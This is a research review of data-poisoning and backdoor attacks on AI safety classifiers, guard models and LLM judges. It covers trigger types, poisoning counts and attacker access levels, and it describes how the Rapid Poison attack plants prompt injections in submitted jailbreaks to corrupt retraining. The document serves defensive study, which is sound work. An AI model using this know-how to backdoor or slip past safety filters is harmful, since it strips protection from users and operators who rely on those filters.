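ToxScreen is a collection of roughly 800 backdoored models for testing methods of finding triggers. Most have nothing to do with filtering. For example, when the trigger is present, some comply with harmful requests and others turn hostile towards a particular person. For the part on guard models, Hughes and colleagues used six general chat models rather than released guard models, and told each one to classify messages as safe or unsafe in a single word.

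The training data contained harmful requests with the trigger, labelled "safe"; the same requests without the trigger, labelled "unsafe"; and harmless requests. For each setup, the researchers also trained a control model on the same data without the poisoned examples. Any large gap between the two models should therefore come from the poison rather than the extra training. The 159 test prompts came from a different public dataset, so a model could not do well just by memorising the training requests.

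| Model | Harmful prompts labelled safe, with trigger | Harmful prompts labelled safe, without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100% | 13% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 1% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 100% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 70% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96% | 8% |

Both columns describe the backdoored model. Hughes and colleagues write that when a backdoor works, the model's results on untriggered prompts stay close to a clean model's, but they don't list the controls' miss rates for this task. They also don't report how many harmless prompts the classifiers flagged, so readers can't calculate the clean accuracy from the paper.

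Each row shows the strongest of several backdoors that the researchers tried on that model. An attacker might achieve these results after some trial and error, but a typical attempt would do worse. The Gemma figure is also uncertain, because the table gives a success rate of 70% while the paper's text gives a range of 83% to 100% for Gemma and two of the Llama models.

Llama-3.1-8B resisted this attack, with success rates of 2% to 15%, and Hughes and colleagues don't explain why. But it was the most susceptible of the six models to another backdoor, which stops a model from refusing harmful requests and worked 82% of the time. Chance may partly explain the low success rates. *SilentCall* (2026), a paper on backdoors that make AI agents take hidden actions, describes 161 training runs on Qwen3-4B. When the amount of poison was close to the minimum needed, random variation between runs determined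 whether the backdoor worked.

A similar model did learn a backdoor when it was trained on far more poisoned examples. Tong and colleagues poisoned quality judges built on three models, using about 10,000 corrupted examples for each. Even the most resistant, the Llama 3 8B judge, gave the attacker's answers the top score 79% of the time, compared with 90% for a Qwen judge and 94% for the Mistral one.

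### Do larger models learn backdoors more easily?

The success rate shows no trend with model size among the ToxScreen classifiers. For the three Llama models, it is 100% at 1 billion parameters, 15% at 8 billion and 96% at 70 billion.

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, did find that larger models generally picked up harmful behaviour faster, although models in Google's Gemma 2 family probably showed the opposite pattern. They fine-tuned 24 models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters on datasets of 5,000 examples, of which at most 2% were harmful. None of the tasks involved labelling text as safe or unsafe. Only one involved a backdoor, which made the model write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year, and the researchers call their evidence on size for that task "inconclusive but suggestive".

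The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. ToxScreen's six models come from four developers, so their design varies along with their size. The smallest model also reached 100%, so the larger ones couldn't score higher. A fairer test would compare how much poison each size needs. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) makes this comparison for two models from one family, in a classification task that included spotting prompt injections (text that tries to override an AI system's instructions). The backdoor became reliable at 23 poisoned examples in the model with 1.5 billion parameters and at 15 or fewer in the one with 7 billion. This supports Bowen and colleagues, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

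### Does only the trigger work?

The 100% for Qwen3-4B is the weakest evidence in the table of a backdoor tied to one trigger, even though the same model missed just 1% of harmful prompts without the trigger. In a search for triggers, Hughes and colleagues added about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, to around 150 test prompts. On the Qwen3-4B classifier, 97% of the random tokens also flipped the label to "safe".

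The model had apparently learned a broader rule than the attacker intended. Every harmful prompt in its training data either had the trigger added and was labelled "safe", or had nothing added and was labelled "unsafe". The rules "safe if this token is there" and "safe if anything odd is there" both fit those examples. In the toy classifier described earlier, the feature t could stand for either the token or anything odd.

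OLMo-3-7B had a milder version of the problem. Its planted trigger ranked 23rd, so 22 other tokens did at least as well. On Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B, the trigger was highly effective and the matched controls had no comparable outlier. These three results are better evidence that a classifier can learn a specific backdoor.

If almost any stray token can make a classifier pass harmful prompts, it is arguably more dangerous than one with a secret trigger, because users could discover the weakness by accident. It is also easier to catch, since a tester who added random words to a few harmful prompts would see the problem immediately, although a test on ordinary prompts would miss it. The Llama Guard experiment lacks a miss rate for harmful prompts without the trigger, but even that figure would not have shown whether only the trigger works. Tong and colleagues would also have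 needed to test decoys, which resemble the trigger but never appeared in the poisoned data.

Related phrases can also set off a backdoor whose trigger is based on meaning. Hughes and colleagues trained one of their refusal backdoors on phrases that refer to a particular US president, and the names of two other presidents set it off too, up to 97% of the time. If a guard model generalised this way, a topic trigger would let through more harmful text than the attacker planned and would be more likely to be noticed.

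In a blog post about the project, Hughes, Xing and colleagues add that a model trained to call code safe when it contained a trigger also called other kinds of text safe when they contained it, but they don't give figures. If guard models behave the same way, poisoned examples from one category of harm could weaken the filter in others.

They also warn that their backdoors are crude. The poisoning made many of the models easier to jailbreak, and they doubt that anyone would deploy a model damaged like this. A real guard dataset might produce a more specific backdoor, since it would probably contain harmful prompts with typos and stray characters, correctly labelled "unsafe". Those examples would contradict the broad rule that Qwen3-4B learned.

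Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a small poisoned dataset that failed to teach a backdoor by itself could produce a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task. They explain that the clean examples help the model identify which feature goes with the planted behaviour.

### Which kinds of trigger work?

Tong and colleagues compared three kinds of trigger on two quality judges, one that scores each answer and one that picks the better of two. They poisoned 10% of the training data, and the attacker could choose which examples to corrupt. The table shows how often the attacker's model got the best possible result.

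| Trigger | Scoring judge, before and after poisoning | Choosing judge, before and after poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 0% → 93.8% | 22.5% → 95.0% |
| Style | 5.0% → 62.5% | 21.2% → 10.0% |
| Sentence structure | 5.0% → 87.5% | 21.2% → 6.3% |

All three triggers worked on the judge that scores answers. Only the rare word worked on the other judge, where the two subtler triggers left the attacker worse off than before. So a trigger that works on one judge may fail on another, even when both start from the same Mistral model.

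The attack on the judge that chooses between two answers was also less stealthy than Tong and colleagues suggest. With the rare-word trigger, the judge's accuracy on clean inputs fell from 78.8% to 53.8%, which they describe as a slight drop, although random guessing would get about 50%.

Neither judge does the same job as a guard model. The older toxicity detectors are closer, but Qi and colleagues poisoned at least a fifth of the training data to plant a sentence-structure trigger. The trigger in the Llama Guard experiment is unknown, so it is still unclear whether a style or sentence-structure trigger would work on a modern guard model at a realistic poisoning rate.

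### How small can the share of poison be?

Hughes and colleagues poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data, mostly 10%, but they don't report misclassification separately for each rate. Tong and colleagues do, for rates from 1% to 20%, using the scoring judge with a rare-word trigger. The number of poisoned examples below assumes a training set of roughly 100,000 examples, the size they describe for their main experiments. Clean accuracy is how often the judge agrees with GPT-4o-mini, which was 45% of the time before poisoning.

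| Poisoning rate | Poisoned examples | Top score for the attacker | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 76.3% | 22.5% |
| 2% | 2,000 | 67.5% | 23.8% |
| 5% | 5,000 | 95.0% | 35.0% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 95.0% | 45.0% |
| 20% | 20,000 | 97.5% | 27.5% |

These figures come from the appendix, and the earlier 81.2% for a 1% rate comes from the main text and a chart. That gap is small for a test of 80 prompts, but the two sources also differ on stealth. In the chart's caption, Tong and colleagues report that clean accuracy drops by around 5 points at the lower rates, while the appendix table shows a drop of 22.5 points at 1%. If the table is right, the 1% attack worked but left the judge grading normal answers at close to chance, which is 20% agreement with GPT-4o-mini when there are five scores.

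Clean accuracy then recovers as the poisoning rate rises to 10% and falls again at 20%. This erratic pattern suggests that it partly reflects chance differences between training runs. The experiment is good evidence that 1% can be enough to plant a backdoor, but it doesn't do much to show that a 1% backdoor is hard to notice.

It also can't show whether the percentage or the number of poisoned examples matters, because the dataset stayed the same size throughout and the two rose together. A 1% rate meant about a thousand poisoned examples. The published dataset sizes for ToxScreen imply that its classifiers were trained on only about 70 to 110 poisoned examples at a 10% rate.

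### Why a count can matter more than a percentage

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data. They held the number fixed and changed the amount of clean data. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They gave larger models more data, as developers normally do, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger.

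With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every model size, even though the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the model with 13 billion parameters,

250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016% of the training data

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data. If the attack had required a fixed percentage of the data, the larger model would have needed about 20 times as many documents.

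The toy classifier shows why this can happen. A clean example without the trigger doesn't change the trigger's weight. If the developer goes through the data once, 250 poisoned examples lower that weight 250 times, whether there are ten thousand clean examples or a million. The poisoned examples contribute a smaller share of the average loss in a larger dataset, but training on it also takes more steps, and the two effects cancel out. If the developer stopped after a fixed number of steps, the percentage would matter again, because training on a larger dataset would stop before reaching as many of the poisoned examples.

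In a real network, clean examples shift weights that the backdoor depends on, so the cancellation is only approximate. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data gradually weakened their backdoors. They also found that a model needed more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same training step, perhaps because it then learned from them in fewer steps.

Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to how developers build guard models. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present, with between 1,000 and 100,000 training examples. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack success rate, and the amount of clean data had little effect. For β poisoned examples in a dataset of n, they fitted the curve

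attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

According to this curve, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000, so a dataset 100 times larger requires only about four more. The exact numbers aren't very reliable, because Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit their results about as well.

These backdoors were also fairly specific to their triggers. Souly and colleagues tested some models with phrases similar to the trigger. One model, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. It behaved normally on 93% of prompts with a similar phrase and on all prompts with neither phrase.

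The number of poisoned examples needed varies between experiments. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German, they needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success, across datasets of three sizes. Changing the size of each training step shifted the requirement from 90 examples to 20. In the *SilentCall* experiments, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data. This supports the idea that the count matters more than the share, but the threshold was three times the often-cited 250.

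### What this means for a guard model's training data

Guard models train on far less data than the language models they start from. The table uses the dataset sizes given earlier to show how different an attack looks when measured by the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. The figure of 250 is only a reference point, because no experiment has established how many poisoned examples it takes to backdoor a guard model.

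| Guard model | Training examples | Size of a 1% attack | 250 examples as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 10,500 | 105 | 2.4% |
| Llama Guard (original) | 13,997 | 140 | 1.8% |
| WildGuard | 86,759 | 868 | 0.29% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 514,617 | 5,146 | 0.05% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.19 million | 11,900 | 0.02% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 2.80 million | 28,000 | 0.009% |

The newer guards are much harder to poison if an attack's success depends on the percentage of training data that is corrupted, since an attacker would need thousands of corrupted examples. But if it depends on the number of corrupted examples, the guards' large training sets give them little protection and make the poison harder to find. A reviewer who read 1,000 random items from Qwen3Guard's training data would have only about a 19% chance of seeing any of 250 poisoned examples.

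*Rapid Poison* (2026) provides some direct evidence that low poisoning rates can work on guards. It describes a different attack that made a guard classifier miss 87% of harmful queries at a 1% poisoning rate. But a result at one rate doesn't show what would happen with a dataset ten times larger.

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned models on datasets about as large as those of the first three guards, but almost all the clean data they added was harmless. They always kept the number of harmful requests with refusals equal to the number of poisoned examples, whereas a guard dataset may contain thousands of harmful prompts correctly labelled "unsafe" for every hundred poisoned ones. Those prompts would not affect the trigger's weight in the toy classifier, but they might make a real guard so confident about harmful content that the trigger needs more poisoned examples to overcome it. Nobody seems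 to have tested this.

The trigger also matters, because a near-constant number of poisoned examples makes sense only if the trigger hardly ever appears in clean data. Suppose an attacker uses a topic that comes up in one of every 500 prompts. A dataset of 10,500 examples would contain about 21 clean prompts on that topic, which 250 poisoned ones would easily outweigh. A dataset of 2.80 million would contain about 5,600. If half of those were harmful and correctly labelled, 2,800 examples would teach the guard to label such prompts unsafe, while 250 would teach it the opposite. A larger dataset should therefore help against triggers that are common topics or styles, but not against a phrase that only the attacker uses.

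## Who could put the poison in?

The people best placed to backdoor a guard model are those who write its labels, publish its weights or work for its developer. Someone who can only put text on the web is in a much weaker position, because the developer decides whether to use that text and how to label it. There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone poisoning a guard model outside research.

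Tong and colleagues tested how much an attacker's access matters, using three levels. At the lowest, the attacker controls only the inputs, like someone who publishes text online and hopes a developer collects it. At the next, the attacker also controls the labels, like a dishonest annotator, but can't choose which examples end up in the training set. At the highest, the attacker controls everything, either by publishing a finished model for others to download or by working for the developer.

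### What each level of access is worth

The experiment used the judge that scores answers from 1 to 5, with a poisoning rate of 10%. The table shows how often the judge gave the attacker's chatbot the top score before and after poisoning.

| What the attacker controls | Rare word | Style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | 0% → 1.25% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Inputs and labels | 0% → 25.0% | 13.8% → 85.0% | 0% → 10.0% |
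| Inputs, labels and choice of examples | 0% → 93.8% | 5.0% → 62.5% | 5.0% → 87.5% |

With the rare word, the judge gave top marks to 1 of 80 answers when the attacker controlled only the inputs, 20 when the attacker also controlled the labels, and 75 when the attacker had full control. Even controlling only the inputs raised the average score from 1.3 to 2.3.

How much the judge learns from the trigger depends on the labels. To imitate a web attacker, Tong and colleagues added the trigger only to answers that already had top marks. The labels were therefore correct and, as with other clean-label poisoning, the judge could learn to predict them with little reliance on the trigger. A dishonest annotator can add the trigger to a bad answer and give it top marks, so that only the trigger explains the score.

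The web attacker may also have had fewer poisoned examples. The original dataset has about equal numbers of each score. If the researchers took a random tenth of 100,000 examples and altered only the answers with the top score, they poisoned about 2,000 examples, compared with 10,000 at the other two levels.

An attacker with full control can avoid wasted relabelling by picking only examples that don't already have the desired label. In a random tenth of the judge's data, about 2,000 of the 10,000 examples would already have top marks. In a guard dataset where half the prompts are harmless, half of a random selection would already be labelled "safe".

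However, this waste is too small to explain the jump from 25% to 93.8%. Under full control, 1,000 poisoned examples gave a success rate of at least 76%, so the 8,000 or so useful ones at the middle level should have worked at least as well. Chance may account for part of the gap. Tong and colleagues report averaging their main results over three runs, but every rate in the table matches a multiple of 1/80 after rounding. Single runs on 80 prompts would produce that pattern, while averages of three runs usually wouldn't.

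Other results also make it hard to say how powerful the middle level is. The style trigger worked better at that level than under full control, but the judge's clean accuracy fell to 23.8%, which is close to chance. For the judge that picks the better of two answers, controlling the labels didn't help the attacker when the trigger was the rare word (27.5% before and 25.0% after), although full control worked very well. The experiment is good evidence that full control is far more powerful than control of the inputs, but it doesn't reliably show how much a dishonest annotator could achieve.

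### Text on the web

Results from poisoning 10% of the training data under full control are very weak evidence of what a web attacker could do to a guard model. For Qwen3Guard, 10% would be 119,000 examples, and the developer would have to collect them all and then label the harmful ones "safe". Correctly labelled examples would teach the guard that the trigger makes no difference.

Tong and colleagues describe an attacker who poisons websites that are later used in a general-purpose model's initial training, but they tested this by altering the judge's own fine-tuning data. Nobody who posts text online could expect to supply a large share of a specialised dataset, so even the lowest level of poisoning in the experiment overstates what such an attacker could do.

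Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how much of a large dataset an outsider could control. They studied ten image datasets that consist of web addresses and captions, so each user has to download the images. Some of the addresses belong to expired domains, and anyone who bought those domains could serve different images from the ones the dataset's maintainers saw. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in any of the ten, but even $1,000 would have bought control of less than 1%.

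The attacker in this scenario can't edit the captions, but can make a caption false by swapping its image, which gives the attacker some control over labels. Carlini and colleagues simulated this by training an image model on a dataset after replacing 1,000 of its images, or 0.00025% of the total. In more than 90% of attempts, they made a safety filter flag an image of their choice as unsafe. This attack caused a false alarm on one chosen image, whereas a backdoored guard passes harmful prompts as safe whenever they contain the trigger.

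They also examined Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots of its articles on a predictable schedule. If someone vandalises an article just before a snapshot, the false text stays in that snapshot even if an editor removes it from the article minutes later. They estimate that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles this way, though they expect limits on editing and bans on abusive accounts to keep the real figure lower.

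Some of these weaknesses have since become harder to exploit. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six of the ten datasets added cryptographic hashes, which are short codes that change if anyone alters the image. The most popular download tool also added an option to check them. But three large datasets that came out after the paper's first release had no hashes. Checking hashes can also discard harmless images, because websites often resize or re-encode them. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes.

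The expired-domain attack matters less for guard models. A guard dataset usually consists of short texts, and even a few million fit in an ordinary download, so the publisher doesn't need to distribute a list of addresses. An attacker who controlled 0.01% of the examples would also have only 119 for Qwen3Guard and one for ShieldGemma.

The web may be a more realistic route into the base models that developers turn into guards, since those models learn from huge amounts of public text. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, cites research in which backdoors in pretrained models survived later adaptation and carried over to new tasks. But a web attacker would have to plant a backdoor that made a future guard answer "safe", probably before its developer had designed the labels. Souly and colleagues also found that further clean training gradually weakens backdoors. I know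 of no experiment that has followed poison from web text through a base model into a finished guard.

### Labels from other people

The publisher of a public safety dataset has more power than a web attacker, because the dataset usually comes with labels. If a developer uses it unchanged, the publisher has chosen the inputs, the labels and which examples to corrupt. The publisher doesn't know what other data the developer will add, but that may not matter much if the attack depends more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the training data. A matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since publication, so it wouldn't reveal poison that was there from the start.

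Developers can take away much of that power by relabelling the data. Meta's red team did this for the first Llama Guard, so anyone who had planted a trigger in Anthropic's conversations would have controlled only the prompts. But relabelling gets expensive as datasets grow, and Qwen3Guard was trained on roughly 100 times as many examples as the first Llama Guard.

Crowd labelling spreads control among many people. If 100 annotators shared 100,000 prompts equally, with one label per prompt, a single dishonest annotator would control 1,000 labels, or 1% of the dataset. If three randomly chosen annotators labelled each prompt and the majority decided, one dishonest annotator could change a result only when an honest annotator made a mistake on the same prompt. Five working together would have a majority on about 0.6% of the prompts, or roughly 590. They could use only the harmful prompts that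 contained their trigger, so they would also need a way to insert the trigger, or one that already occurs in the data, such as a topic.

Some annotators also write the inputs. Tong and colleagues cite a dataset for which Anthropic's annotators wrote prompts, sent them to two models and rated the answers. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes research on planting backdoors through this kind of feedback. That research targets reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. The same method could plausibly work on a guard because its job is similar, but a reward model learns preferences between answers rather than a fixed safety label.

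User reports are easier to manipulate than paid annotation because anyone with an account can send them. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, warn that attackers could provoke bad answers from a chatbot and then give them a thumbs-up, so that the developer trains on the false praise. A guard's developer faces the same risk if it treats complaints about blocked messages as proof that the messages were safe, especially if it regularly retrains the guard on new attacks. The potential damage depends on whether anyone reviews the reports before training.

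Many developers now use other models to label their training data. A backdoor in the labelling model would not automatically pass to the new guard, because the labelling model behaves normally on text without the trigger. If the trigger occurs naturally in one of every 100,000 prompts, a dataset of 1.19 million would contain about 12 examples, most of them probably harmless. For the backdoor to spread, someone would also have to add harmful prompts with the trigger to the unlabelled data. The labelling model would then mark them "safe", so an attacker who controls only the inputs could get the same false labels that a dishonest annotator could provide.

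Alibaba used several models to label data for Qwen3Guard, which should reduce this risk because one bad vote needn't decide the label. But they were all Qwen models. If they share training data, they may share blind spots or even a backdoor, and voting would then offer less protection than it would with the same number of independent models.

### Ready-made models and insiders

Anyone can fine-tune an open guard model and publish the result, perhaps as a version for medical advice or for a language the original handles badly. Others publish adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how an existing model behaves. A developer who downloads either one trusts the publisher with everything that Tong and colleagues' strongest attacker controlled. The developer never sees the training data, so the publisher doesn't have to hide the poison from a reviewer.

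In July 2026, Digital Trends reported that Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, had backdoored an open model in about an hour for under $100, using ten poisoned examples to make it produce vulnerable code. The model wasn't a guard, and other experiments needed many more examples, but the result suggests that cost would deter few attackers.

In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that an attacker can backdoor vision-language moderation models, which check images, by editing their weights directly, without any poisoned data. Inspecting the original training set would therefore not reveal a backdoor that someone later added to a copy of the model.

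Downloading a guard from its official page is safer than using an unknown copy, but the available checks are limited. A digital signature can confirm who published a file and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't show how the model behaves. *Agents of Chaos* makes the same point about records of a model's origins. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models and datasets, has introduced signing and automated scanning. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), few publishers use these tools, and there is no standard integrity check across platforms. The survey adds that a safer file format can stop a model file from running malicious code but doesn't prevent the model from giving malicious answers.

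An insider at the guard's developer could change the data, the labels or the final weights. Banerjee and Aarne argue that companies may check private fine-tuning data less carefully than web data, because they expect attacks to come from outside. An insider could also study the company's data filters and write poisoned examples to get past them, or replace the finished model with a poisoned one. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signing each saved version of a model so that a swap could be detected. Signing wouldn't help if the poison went in before the first signature.

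Insiders have simpler ways to defeat a filter, such as adding an exception to the code around it. But a colleague reviewing the code could spot the exception, whereas a backdoor in the weights could go unnoticed long after the person who planted it had left. There is some precedent for insider sabotage. Reese and colleagues cite reports that an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, interfered with model training by making unauthorised code changes. Most of the other insider cases they describe involve theft of trade secrets.

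Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely. They don't consider financially motivated criminals a leading threat, because ransomware and data theft pay better. But they are writing about the most advanced general-purpose models, and filters may attract different attackers, since spammers and fraudsters profit directly when a filter lets their messages through.

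### Has anyone done it?

Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers were "not currently being seen in the wild". Their programme had tried its detection methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. The closest case they cite is Gmail's spam filter, where attackers used the training data to gradually change what the filter classified as spam, but didn't plant a hidden trigger.

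Banerjee and Aarne, by contrast, write that attacks of this kind are already happening. In their example, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, and that text later became training data for DeepSeek R1, a language model from China. They report that this let users bypass the model's safety training. Their source is an article that Pliny co-wrote, so the claim needs independent confirmation. If the claim is correct, web poisoning has worked on a deployed model, though R1 is a main model rather than a guard.

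Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had used the expired-domain attack on two of the image datasets they studied. They searched for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. In one dataset they found one such domain, whose new owner was showing advertisements. They found none in the other, but there they checked only a sample of the domains with altered images.

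Criminals use model-sharing sites, but the confirmed cases involve conventional malware. In May 2026, someone uploaded a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information from text. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), the page showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, a number the attackers had probably inflated. The download included a program that stole passwords and other data from Windows computers. The attackers could as easily have uploaded a working filter with a backdoor, which victims would have had less reason to notice.

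*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. They relied on hidden malware and on tampering with the template that formats a user's prompt. One person ran the scan and searched for suspicious files, so it gives almost no indication of how many models have backdoors in their weights.

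A break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 came closer to the supply of training data. Kumari reports in *Decoded* that it began with a malicious dataset that exploited flaws in the system for processing uploads. OpenAI later confirmed that its own models had carried out the attack during a security test. Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruders had altered public models or datasets. An intruder who altered them could have poisoned data for many developers at once.

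The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that nobody has backdoored a guard model. Guards regularly miss harmful text without any attack, so if a trigger let a harmful prompt through, an operator who found the prompt would probably treat it as an ordinary miss.

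## Can a filter that keeps learning from new attacks be poisoned through them?

Such a filter can be poisoned, at least in experiments. When operators find a harmful prompt that their guard model missed, they may retrain the guard to catch similar ones. Whoever wrote the prompt has then written some of the guard's training data. In *Rapid Poison*, researchers from Princeton, Anthropic and three other institutions corrupted about 1% of a guard's training examples this way. One of their poisoned guards blocked 98% of harmless questions on professional law. Another missed 96% of harmful requests that contained the backdoor trigger.

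### How Rapid Response works

The retraining method comes from *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024). Nobody had built a filter that resists every jailbreak, and attackers had publicly broken even strong defences within hours of release. Peng and colleagues therefore aimed to block each new kind of jailbreak soon after it appeared, rather than all of them in advance.

The operator first has to notice that a jailbreak got through. Peng and colleagues assume this happens only afterward, because carefully checking every answer while the user waits would be too slow or expensive. Next, a language model summarises the jailbreak's strategy and writes many variants that use it to ask for other harmful things, a step Peng and colleagues call proliferation. Finally, the operator fine-tunes the guard on the variants, labelled "unsafe", and ordinary user prompts, labelled "safe".

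They tested this on six jailbreaking strategies, with Llama Guard 2 as the input filter for three different chat models. They retrained the guard on variants of just one example of each strategy. Retraining cut the success rate of further attacks by 99.6% for the same strategies and by 93.6% for altered versions of them. Much of this improvement came from the variants: about 12% of attacks still succeeded when the guard was trained only on repeated copies of the original examples, compared with 1.3% when it was trained on up to 1,000 variants per strategy. The retrained guard refused only a few more ordinary prompts than before, although its training had included prompts from the same collection.

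Anthropic adopted the method in May 2025 for the filters it introduced with Claude Opus 4. These filters focused at first on biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company finds new jailbreaks by monitoring past conversations, paying outside researchers to report them, and hiring firms to watch public forums and black markets.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test on about 16,000 prompts from people who had tried to break earlier filters. Training on variants of the older half cut the attack success rate on the newer half from 11% to 0.53%. Creating a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, though deployment could add days. The false positive rate on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

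### Attackers who write training data

Rapid Response gives outsiders a more predictable way to get text into the training data than posting it on the web. If a jailbreak works and the operator notices, its variants will probably go into the training data labeled "unsafe".

Peng and colleagues warned that attackers who knew how the method worked might find ways to exploit it. In *Paragraph*, Newsome, Karp and Song (2006) had already shown a similar problem in computer security, where an attacker could stop a system from learning to recognise computer worms accurately even if every training sample was correctly labelled. They also described how to use the same attacks against spam filters.

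Proliferation multiplies the attacker's influence. In the *Rapid Poison* experiments, 18 poisoned submissions led to about 60 training examples, or 1% of a dataset of 6,000. But the 18 submissions were 2% of all the jailbreaks collected and 6% of those that used the same strategy. Shares that large might be easy to reach if an operator collects a few hundred jailbreaks, but much harder if it collects tens of thousands.

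The researchers also write that one submission can expand into hundreds of poisoned examples, but in their own experiments it expanded into three or four. Their claim better fits the original Rapid Response test, where a single example of a new strategy produced up to 1,000 variants.

### Blocking harmless prompts

The attacker in *Rapid Poison* can submit jailbreaks and alter their wording, but can't change any labels or the examples labelled "safe". Each submission must still work as a jailbreak, or the operator would have no reason to collect it. The attack relies mainly on a prompt injection inside the submission, aimed at the model that writes the variants.

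The researchers poisoned Llama Guard 4. They used several of Google's Gemini models to write the variants because GPT and Claude models refused the task. They didn't test Anthropic's classifiers, which also learn from synthetic examples of permitted uses.

They first tried to make the guard block one kind of harmless prompt. The table shows results at a 1% poisoning rate. Guards that went through the same process without poison blocked almost none of the prompts in the first two rows.

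| What the attacker targeted | Targeted prompts blocked | Other prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A text format | 91% to 100% | 0% to 23% in other formats |
| An academic or professional subject | 47% to 98% | 4.7% on average in other subjects |
| The name of an AI assistant | 98% | 19% with a rival assistant's name |

The last row shows the best result for a single name. In another training round, attacks on one assistant's name also made the filter block 30% to 56% of prompts that named a rival.

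An attacker might do this to hurt a competitor, since users of the filtered chatbot would stop getting answers about the competitor's products. The operator might also loosen the filter in response to too many false alarms, which would let more real jailbreaks through.

The attack's effect on ordinary prompts in general is less clear. *Rapid Poison* says in its introduction that up to 88% of them are blocked at a 1% poisoning rate, but its main results show 39% to 50% blocked at a 5% rate, compared with 0.8% to 3.2% for a clean guard. Even the lower figures would make a filter unusable, but an operator would notice almost immediately.

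### Letting harmful prompts through

The researchers' second aim was to plant a backdoor. They tried three triggers, again at a 1% poisoning rate, and tested each on 100 harmful requests. The poisoned guard missed 96% of them when the trigger was a common type of request, 87% when it was a set of references to a well-known fictional world, and 73% when it was an instruction about writing style. A clean guard missed 6% of the requests with the fictional references.

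The backdoors worked less reliably on jailbreaks, which the guard had just learned to catch. With the fictional references, the guard missed 55% of one kind of jailbreak, while a clean guard missed none. With the writing-style trigger, it missed between 22% and 66% of two kinds but caught every jailbreak that used a cipher.

Rewording a trigger didn't disable it. A longer version of the style instruction, which had never appeared in training, raised the miss rate on harmful requests from 73% to 98%. A blocklist of known trigger phrases would therefore give little protection.

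The guard was responding to more than just extra text. The researchers compared its internal activity when harmful prompts contained the trigger and when the same prompts contained random text of equal length. In the later layers, activity for the prompts with random text still resembled that for unsafe prompts, while activity for those with the trigger moved towards that for safe prompts. They ran this check for only one trigger, but it is better evidence of a specific backdoor than the ToxScreen result for Qwen3-4B, where almost any random token worked.

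The backdoor also formed in both Llama Guard 4 and Prompt Guard 2, a much smaller Meta classifier, when the researchers put poisoned examples directly into the training data, without a model writing variants. So the weakness is in how these classifiers learn, and proliferation is one way to exploit it.

### Why control of one class can be enough

The attacks described earlier put the trigger into examples labelled "safe". This attacker can't add any, but a classifier also learns from what a class lacks. In a simple classifier that counts features, the evidence that a feature gives for "safe" is

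P(feature | safe) / P(feature | unsafe)

If a feature appears in 1% of the safe examples and 1% of the unsafe ones, the ratio of the safe share to the unsafe share is 1, and the feature doesn't help distinguish the classes. If the unsafe share falls to 0.01%, the ratio rises to 100 and the feature counts strongly towards "safe", even though nobody has changed the safe examples.

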